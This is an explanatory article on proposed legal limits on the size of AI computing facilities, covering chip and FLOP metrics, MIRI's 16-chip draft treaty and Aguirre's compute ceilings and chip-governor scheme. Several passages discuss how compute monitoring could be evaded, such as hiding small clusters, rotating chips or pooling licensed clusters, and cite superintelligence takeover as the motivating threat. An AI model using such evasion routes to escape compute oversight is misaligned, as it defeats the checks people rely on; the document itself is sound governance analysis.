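# Proposed numerical limits on the size of AI computing facilities

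## What a limit on facility size is and how it is measured

A facility limit is a numerical threshold for the size of a computing site. When a site exceeds the threshold, its owner becomes subject to a legal duty or a prohibition. The limits apply to data centers, which are industrial buildings that house large numbers of computers, if they contain chips made for training and running AI models. Treaty drafts, bills, research papers and one American executive order contain such limits. The limits are measured in chips, operations per second or megawatts, and range from sixteen chips to about a hundred thousand.

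Training thresholds, which are more familiar in AI law, apply to the total computation used to train one model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A facility limit, by contrast, applies however the owner uses the machines. Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it concerns the possession of computing infrastructure, which can run finished models as well as train new ones.

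### Why count buildings and chips

The main argument for limiting facility size is that nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and by then control may be hard to regain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that a single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, and that anyone who steals or downloads the model can easily share more copies. A large data center, by contrast, takes months or years to build, and an inspector can count its chips before the first training run starts. Heim and Koessler similarly note that a developer can estimate training computation in advance, whereas tests of ability come too late to serve as a first filter.

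Rules that apply in advance need some justification, since most regulation penalizes harm after it happens. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) accept such rules where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. Someone who doubts that AI poses risks on that scale has much less reason to want a facility limit on safety grounds.

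Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. Data and algorithms spread easily once someone publishes them.

Some outsiders already estimate the size of AI facilities, so their accuracy is partly known. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the working notes of a research group that catalogs large AI data centers, describes searching satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The analysts then estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin,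 they first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building, because they had mistaken condensers for cooling towers. As of December 3, 2026, the group estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a margin of error from 30 to 79 percent.

Satellites can reliably detect only sites of about 10 megawatts or more, equivalent to roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues say regulators would need reports from the operators to learn that. A facility limit therefore identifies who could train a powerful model without showing whether they are doing so.

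### Chips, operations and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic of machine learning. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a whole site.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count of them means little. Most analysts instead convert to H100-equivalents, based on the H100, the most widely used chip in 2023 and 2024. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It sets the unit at 990 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's speed when each number is stored in 16 bits. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high, on the grounds that major laboratories now widely train in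 8 bits. The choice rarely changes the count much, because most chips roughly double their speed when the number of bits is halved. A chip that is twice as fast as an H100 in one format is therefore usually about twice as fast in the other. Both versions of the unit use data-sheet speed, which can differ from real performance.

Megawatts measure the electricity a site can draw. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but a standard server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Other computing equipment adds about 14 percent, so a thousand H100s need about 1.45 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers alone. Cooling and other overhead raise the facility's total to between 1.7 and 2 megawatts. A limit in megawatts is therefore uncertain by 20 to 40 percent if the law does not specify whether the limit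 applies to IT power or total facility power.

Power is also a rough guide to computing speed, because newer or better chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI site in the world, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 therefore has about 50 percent more computing per megawatt, and the same cap in megawatts would allow that much more computing there.

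*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises another weakness of megawatt rules. A duty to declare every data center above, say, 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, most of which have no AI chips and some of which run classified government networks. The paper recommends counting the chips directly. However, a facility's power capacity leaves evidence outside the building, in permits and cooling equipment, while a chip count usually requires the owner's cooperation or an on-site inspection.

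### A total mistaken for a speed

FLOP measures total operations, and FLOP/s measures operations per second. People often confuse the two, which differ as distance differs from speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used both. It required companies to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and any computing cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023).

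SecurityWeek's 2024 news report *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* confused total operations with operations per second. It gave the training threshold as 100 septillion (10^26) "calculations each second" and made the same mistake with the European threshold of 10^25. A machine would need about 100 billion H100s to perform 10^26 operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a statute with the same error would not apply to any existing site.

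Readers can confuse totals with speeds because the "s" in "FLOPs" can mean either a plural or "per second". Heim and Koessler prefer "FLOP" for totals partly for this reason, and careful drafters write "FLOP/s" for speeds.

### From a site to a training run

A single formula connects the two quantities. The European Commission (2025) uses it in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether a model has crossed a threshold in the AI Act:

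total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step in the calculation to finish.

Take a site with 1,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the sum is

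1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days at the same utilization. A site at the executive order's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach that total in 29 days.

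Every term on the right-hand side is open to dispute, and time matters most. A limit on chips restricts how fast a site can compute but not how much it computes in total. In a year, the 1,000 chips in the example would reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, that leading training runs usually last two to four months, and they think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. Anyone who derives a facility limit from a training threshold has to assume how long a run will last.

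Utilization varies too. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues allow 20 to 60 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21 percent on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips during steady training, and 18 percent when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. With no change in the building, the example yields 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 21 percent utilization and 4.6 × 10^24 at 60 percent, almost three times as much.

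Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can also double the number of operations. If utilization stays the same, the same thousand chips then perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so the switch moves a model closer to the training threshold without changing the site's size in H100-equivalents.

Definitions also differ on which chips belong to one site. The executive order counted machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. MIRI's draft also covers chips in different places if they are networked to work together. Epoch AI's catalog groups buildings that have a common owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not they are networked. A company with three linked halls in three towns could therefore have three small sites or one large one, depending on the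 definition.

### What happens when a site passes the number

Two proposals can share a figure and have very different effects, because a number can trigger four different things.

| Trigger | Existing site above the number | Planned site above the number |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owner reports it; it keeps running | Owner reports it; construction goes ahead |
| Monitoring | Keeps running under outside checks | May open under outside checks |
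| Freeze on growth | Keeps running but may not expand | May not go ahead |
| Prohibition (a cap) | Must shrink or close | May not go ahead |

Registration is the least demanding requirement. Under Executive Order 14110, the owner of a large cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. Monitoring means someone other than the owner checks what the chips are doing. In the plan from Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in every monitored facility. Both requirements allow a site to operate at any size, and the thresholds that trigger them both count here as registration thresholds.

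A freeze and a cap treat existing facilities differently. If the limit were 100 megawatts, a freeze would let Colossus 2 keep running at more than twelve times that size, whereas a cap would force its owner to dismantle or switch off most of it. A freeze is easier on current owners, and it also preserves any lead they have over companies that have not yet built.

Some proposals combine triggers, which makes them easy to misreport. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. This rule caps how many chips a person can keep in a garage. For a data center that accepts inspectors, it is only a monitoring threshold, and a separate rule prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

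### Where the numbers come from

Proponents justify their figures in four main ways. Some would freeze computing at today's level because they consider the present risk tolerable and think larger sites would add to it. Others want a limit some margin below today's level because, as Scher and colleagues argue for their training thresholds, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could do enormous damage. A third group starts with a training run it considers too dangerous, assumes a duration and a utilization, and solves the formula for the number of chips. A fourth starts with breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from permitted activity to a dangerous capability, and picks a size small enough for inspectors to catch the violation first.

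## A limit far below today's largest sites: sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, set the limit in their draft agreement far below the size of today's large sites to leave a margin of safety. They published the draft in November 2025 as an example of a treaty that could stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would maintain the halt until developers could build such systems safely, which the authors think may take decades.

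Under the draft, AI chips with a combined speed of more than 16 H100-equivalents may exist only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 92,000 times their combined computing speed.

Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study. They kept the figures in a 2026 conference version, and MIRI's *Summary* repeated them in May 2026.

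### What may stay open

The cap applies only to unmonitored sites, so Colossus 2 could keep operating once the American government had declared it to the coalition and inspectors could check its chips. It could then run existing AI models, do computing unrelated to AI, and train models below certain thresholds. However, MIRI says a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify how it uses its chips.

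Private companies would keep their chips. According to the commentary on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller collections might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. The commentary says this wouldn't be too great a burden, since cloud computing customers already use chips remotely.

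Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility, though the smallest clusters could take two years to find, according to an appendix. Scher and colleagues would also require a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, updated at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moves them. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner could not drop broken chips from the count and repair them later.

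The draft calls a group of chips above the limit a "covered chip cluster". Two standard servers with eight H100s each hold exactly 16 chips, so they may stay in an ordinary building without monitoring. A third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rule. One GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized NVIDIA machine with 72 newer chips, exceeds the limit by itself.

Chips in separate places count together if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, even if the chips aren't working on the same job. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so ordinary users are unlikely to form a covered cluster by accident. The draft would also bar owners from rotating chips among small sites to avoid inspection. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales, but they would not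 have to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have cataloged the clusters.

### The training thresholds behind the limit

The 16-chip limit is meant to make it impractically slow to break a separate set of rules on training. Under those rules, anyone could train a model using up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. A larger run would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

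A stricter ban, at 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, which is further training after a model's initial large-scale training. The draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download, so a treaty cannot realistically stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could stop people from changing them substantially.

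To get a monitored run approved, the developer would have to give the coalition's staff all the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, which is meant to keep out algorithms developed in violation of the agreement's research ban. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

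Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach these thresholds. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and 50 percent utilization. The cluster's effective speed is then

16 × (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.50 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that speed, sixteen chips need about 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The authors call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 30 percent utilization, performing 10^24 operations would take 3.3 years.

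An unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in about a week, which the authors accept. They rely on a two-year run being too long for most violators. MIRI adds that such a run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

The limit is much less effective at enforcing the post-training ban. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Someone could, in about that time, download a strong existing model and give it more additional training than the agreement allows, on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The paper's explanation of the 16-chip limit gives times only for the other two thresholds.

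Under the same assumptions, however, a large declared site such as Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. Counting its chips would not prevent a forbidden run, so the agreement depends on inspectors seeing what the chips are computing.

### Why the authors chose sixteen

The numbers are this low mainly because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error in predicting text falls as training computation grows, but that error has no simple relation to what the model can do in the world. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both have been improving fast.

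MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. The team would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew they were safe, but it doesn't know where the danger begins, so it recommends staying below the current frontier.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the ceiling. A run at the ceiling would cost only around a million dollars, according to MIRI, so the ban would affect many developers besides the richest laboratories.

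The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers but don't forbid training above these thresholds. One reader of MIRI's post thought that legislators had chosen their thresholds more for political feasibility than for safety. The team agreed that this was partly why it published its own analysis, which focuses on safety.

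Arms control offers precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out thousands of nuclear warheads each. These treaties don't help with choosing the number for AI, because their negotiators knew what a battleship or a warhead could do.

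MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. The second bet looks too narrow. Inspectors can keep new algorithms out of declared runs above 10^22 FLOP, but an unmonitored private cluster of 16 chips could go well past that total in a few months with nobody checking its algorithms.

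#### Hobbyists and university laboratories

The authors also wanted to avoid restricting ordinary computer users. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s and that nobody would exceed the limit with a few old game consoles. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a hobbyist would need roughly 50 to 160 ordinary machines to reach the limit.

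A footnote in MIRI's summary describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory could keep its current machines, but if it bought one more server, it might have to move everything into a monitored building. The limit would therefore affect academic research more than the comparison with game consoles suggests.

#### Enforcement

A lower limit is also harder to enforce, and a limit chosen mainly for ease of enforcement would have been much higher than 16 chips. Large data centers are conspicuous, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because smaller limits would be less and less feasible. MIRI concedes that even a 16-chip cluster probably can't be monitored reliably.

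Another reader of MIRI's post thought enforcement should be the central consideration. This reader considered it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to train a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in about 27 hours, and a 16-chip cluster would need less than two hours under MIRI's assumptions. No realistic inspection system could prevent such training, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on preventing it. This is a serious difficulty for any facility limit, because a limit helps only if dangerous training needs far more hardware than people can easily hide.

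### The book's figure of eight

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that monitoring should begin above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, a lower figure than the draft agreement's. A footnote to *Article II* of the treaty draft on the book's website says that 16 is twice the number the book mentions as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time.

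The book's limit of eight chips, like the draft's limit of 16, applies to unmonitored chips. On the website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* discusses making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs". The word "say" suggests that nobody derived the number from a calculation. Eight is also the number of H100s in one standard server.

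The website defends a low limit by comparing two mistakes. If the limit is too low, it says, a few people who could spend at least $270,000 on nine H100s lose the chance to pursue interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. Someone who accepts that comparison has little reason to look for the exact size at which a cluster becomes risky.

However, the same comparison would favor four chips over eight, and two over four, so it cannot set the limit by itself. The draft agreement doesn't go below sixteen mainly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce and could affect ordinary users. Scher and colleagues say the limit might still have to come down to eight. Halving it would double every training time, so an unmonitored cluster would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 146 days to reach the post-training limit.

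### Is sixteen needlessly low?

Some readers of the proposal thought the limit was much stricter than the evidence required. One calculated that 16 H100s, running at 16-bit speed and 50 percent utilization, would need 1,981 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the largest at the time. In practice, the cluster has too little memory to do the run at all. The reader argued that the limit could be higher without much danger, since runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe.

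The same reader calculated that the limit could be more generous, at about 64 H100s. This assumes that algorithms become ten times as efficient and that a private cluster should still need about 50 years to produce a model as good as the best existing ones.

The team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of total training compute, which was 10^24 FLOP in the draft and 5 × 10^26 in the objection. It recommended using the speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which reduces the 1,981 years to about 1,000. The times below all use MIRI's assumptions.

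| Unmonitored H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months | 250 years |

With 64 chips, a private owner could reach the draft's absolute ceiling in six months. That is unacceptable if 10^24 FLOP might be dangerous, and harmless if danger begins somewhere above 5 × 10^26.

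MIRI accepts part of the objection. When it published its reasoning, it did not consider existing frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also doubted that existing tests could show how capable a model was. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but it is still some evidence, and the draft's numbers barely reflect it.

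Algorithmic progress is the stronger part of MIRI's answer. As algorithms and data improve, developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability, so a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year. MIRI expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect and wanted the thresholds to allow for that delay. It cites an estimate that the required computation falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the objector's tenfold allowance would last little more than two years, not 50. A single invention can use up most of that allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the required computation about sevenfold.

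The draft would ban the research that produces such improvements. If the ban worked, the tenfold allowance might last for decades, and a limit of 64 chips would be much easier to defend. If it failed completely and the threefold trend continued, a limit that started at 16 would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. So the research ban matters more than the choice between 16 and 64. The lower limit mainly gives more time if the ban partly fails. At a threefold yearly rate of improvement, a limit four times lower adds about 15 months.

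The 1,981-year figure also assumes that the owner trains a new model from scratch. Someone who starts with a downloaded model benefits from all the computation already used to train it, and 16 chips can then add a good deal in a few months. The figure doesn't apply to running a finished model either. Scher and colleagues say that once an AI exists that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, governments would need to control the use of models as well as their training. Their draft concentrates on training because they hoped to stop AI development before that point.

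On the available evidence, the objection shows that a limit of 16 chips leaves a very large margin against repeating the biggest runs of 2025 from scratch with 2025 methods, but not that the margin is useless. The authors give good reasons to stay below the frontier but no calculation that leads to 16 in particular. Their arithmetic starts from the 10^24 ceiling, which is itself a guess.

### Who could change the number

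The numbers in the draft are provisional, and a Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General, would be responsible for revising them. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would sit above this body. The technical body could propose a new cluster limit or training threshold, and either country could veto it.

Scher and colleagues would let the Director-General impose a new cluster limit before the Council approves it if waiting would pose a security risk. The limit could take effect immediately and last for 30 days, after which keeping it would require the Council's approval. Changes to the main text of the agreement would need a formal amendment with the consent of every Council member. A conference would review the agreement every three years, although Scher and colleagues say this interval may prove too long for a field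 that moves so fast.

The technical body could get some of its evidence by testing models that developers had trained under monitoring, to see how capable a model a given amount of computation now produced. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP were much more capable than earlier models trained with the same amount, this would suggest that algorithms had improved despite the research ban and that the limits should be lowered. The tests would miss improvements used only on unmonitored chips.

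Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the rules from short-term pressure to relax them, but it could also prevent the coalition from tightening them. If the Director-General cut the limit from 16 chips to 8 and either the United States or China refused to approve the change, the limit would return to 16 after 30 days, even if the evidence for the cut was sound.

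## Limits worked back from a training run judged too dangerous

Anthony Aguirre, like Scher and colleagues, starts from a training run he wants governments to forbid, but his ceiling is a thousand times higher than theirs. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes two worldwide limits. The total computation used to produce any AI model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s.

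The speed limit matters more for the size of a site, because a system's speed depends on how many chips it has. Aguirre would prohibit any system faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure, but only as a trigger for reporting.

### Why limit both training and speed

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the earlier version of the essay, argued for limiting training because more training computation had reliably made models more capable, but nobody could predict what the new abilities would be. He didn't claim to know the size at which people would lose control, but he argued for stopping early because a developer that has spent heavily on a system will want to use it, and because someone may leak or steal it.

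This argument supports having a ceiling but doesn't explain why it should be 10^27. In a note to the 2025 chapter, Aguirre says that no AI system had yet used that much computation, and that a larger or smaller number might prove justified as researchers learn how ability grows with computation. The largest runs of mid-2025 used about half as much, so his ceiling would have let developers roughly double their biggest run.

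A limit on training alone would still let someone run thousands of copies of a permitted model together. In 2024 Aguirre argued that many highly capable systems, running in parallel at high speed and sharing what they learned, would probably amount to a superhuman system. He also expected groups of AI systems to find better ways of working together within hours or weeks, depending on how fast they could run. The speed limit is meant to slow that process.

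Aguirre thinks the two limits could prevent a runaway superintelligence but concedes that they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He is particularly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He says a computation limit would have to be quite low to prevent AGI, so he wants other laws to deal with it.

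Under the rules in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training an AGI, and its executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. A developer could avoid the strictest liability by staying below 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the respective limits. Training or using a system above either limit would be illegal until an international agreement raised that limit.

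### Counting the computation behind a model

Aguirre's 10^27 limit applies to every computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation, training, later fine-tuning and the training of any other AI model that supplied data. The count goes back to the last point where a human significantly changed the input.

Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP training a small model on text from a larger one that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under Aguirre's rule, the small model's total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so it would be illegal even though each run stayed under the limit. The rule also covers someone who downloads a strong model and trains it further, because the new total includes all the compute used to train the original. Scher and colleagues needed a separate, lower threshold for that case.

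Failed attempts don't count if a person chose which ones to discard. A company could therefore train ten models at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each and keep the best. If software made the choice, the discarded runs would presumably count, since their results affected the outcome.

Running a model also adds to the total. A system that ran continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s, with each step depending on the one before, would accumulate 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, not counting its training.

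An inspector couldn't establish this history by counting chips. Aguirre would at first accept good-faith estimates, which companies would file every quarter for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Later, companies would have to attach cryptographic proof of the total to each output. The 10^27 limit depends on this record, which is much more demanding than any record a facility limit requires.

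### What the speed limit implies for a site

Aguirre's speed limit applies to an AI system, wherever its chips are, rather than to a building. He defines speed as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time taken to produce that output. For one model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster running it.

The limit can still be converted into chips. With 16-bit arithmetic, which Aguirre's 2024 essay uses as its standard, the number is

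10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

A site of that size would need about 146 megawatts of IT power. If its owner used all of it for training at 50 percent utilization, it would reach the training limit in

10^27 FLOP ÷ (0.50 × 10^20 FLOP/s) = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days.

A cap on buildings set at the speed limit would therefore slow a run of 10^27 FLOP but wouldn't prevent it. To finish in 90 days, a typical length for a leading run, a developer would need about 260,000 H100s. At 30 percent utilization, the capped site would take 386 days, which is longer than the one year that Erben and colleagues consider a likely maximum for a run.

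Aguirre himself proposes no such cap. His two limits would not force the owner of Colossus 2 to close or shrink it. The site has enough chips to run 14 separate AI systems at the full permitted speed, and at 50 percent utilization it could perform 10^27 operations in 16 days. The owner would only have to stop each training run before it passed that total and keep the systems separate.

It is hard to check whether systems are being kept separate. Aguirre's limit covers a system of "connected neural networks and other software", so a million copies of a chatbot should count as one system if they pass work to one another, but not if they only answer unrelated questions. The same chips could therefore go from legal to illegal within hours, depending on the messages between programs.

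The limit would also do little to prevent the danger from large groups of AIs, which Aguirre gives as a reason for having one. He estimated that a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed. A system at 10^20 FLOP/s could therefore run 10,000 to 100,000 such models working together. Newer models may need more computation for each answer, which would reduce the number.

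### From a voluntary pause to licensed chips

In his second appendix, Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the limits, starting with the United States. Citing national security, the executive branch would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. American officials would urge other countries to take similar steps and warn them that the United States might lift its pause if they refused.

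Within about a year, an American agency would require companies to register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would also have to build controls into their products. Any cluster with fast connections and a speed of at least 10^18 FLOP/s would regularly need permission to keep computing.

A remote supervisor, which Aguirre calls a governor, would give this permission. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages to show that they were authentic. The governor would receive reports on the chip's activity and license a certain amount of computation. Once the chip had used that amount, it would stop until the governor sent another license.

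The governor could also give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. This is the closest Aguirre comes to a limit on the size of a facility, because a chip that can connect only to a fixed group cannot join a larger cluster. In 2024 he suggested that governments could begin enforcing the speed limit by restricting how many chips can communicate at high bandwidth. A more precise version would make a system wait between steps once it had used a set amount of computation.

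Aguirre notes that a threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s. He also equates it to about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million, but this figure holds only for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so reaching the threshold would take about 440 of them. If a law didn't specify the numerical precision, owners of between about 100 and 440 B200s wouldn't know whether they needed permission.

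Aguirre's threshold is low enough to make a secret violation of his training limit impractical. A cluster just under 10^18 FLOP/s, at 50 percent utilization, would need about 63 years to reach his ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about four years at the same 16-bit precision, or in two years at the 8-bit precision that MIRI assumes. Aguirre can exempt clusters 60 times larger and still leave a wider margin only because his ceiling is 1,000 times higher. A cluster just under his threshold could reach MIRI's ceiling in about 23 days.

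Next, the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Members would hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones and restrict exports of the best hardware to countries outside the agreement. Chips would then send reports directly to the agency as well as to the governor. The agency could lower the limits if algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something like a proof of safety.

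Aguirre argues that all this would require little surveillance, because a handful of companies design and make the relevant chips and the machines that produce them. The governor would receive reports on activity but not the data or the models. That protects trade secrets, but it also means the reports would show how much a cluster had computed and not what. A company could get licenses for several clusters to run existing models and then use the clusters together to train a new one. To rule this out, the authorities would need what Aguirre calls attested training, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model.

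Existing chips are another difficulty. Aguirre thinks software and firmware updates could provide many of the controls at first, but he says robust controls would require changes to later generations of hardware. An owner who planned to break the rules would have good reason to keep old chips and refuse the updates.

### How the figures changed

Aguirre's speed limit is ten thousand times higher in the 2025 essay than in the earlier version, and his training limit is ten times higher.

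| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Registration of training runs | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ceiling on running speed | 10^16 FLOP/s (10 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) |
| Clusters that need permission | 10^16 FLOP/s (10 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) |

The earlier speed limit was meant to keep AI systems at about the speed of human thought. Aguirre used leaked figures indicating that GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations to produce one token, a short piece of text, and assumed that a person thinks at about seven tokens a second. Multiplying these gives about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity also fall between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

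He also noted that a machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years would, coincidentally, perform about 10^25 operations, close to the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4's training. These coincidences explain why someone would choose 10^16 over 10^14 or 10^18, but they don't show that a faster machine would be dangerous.

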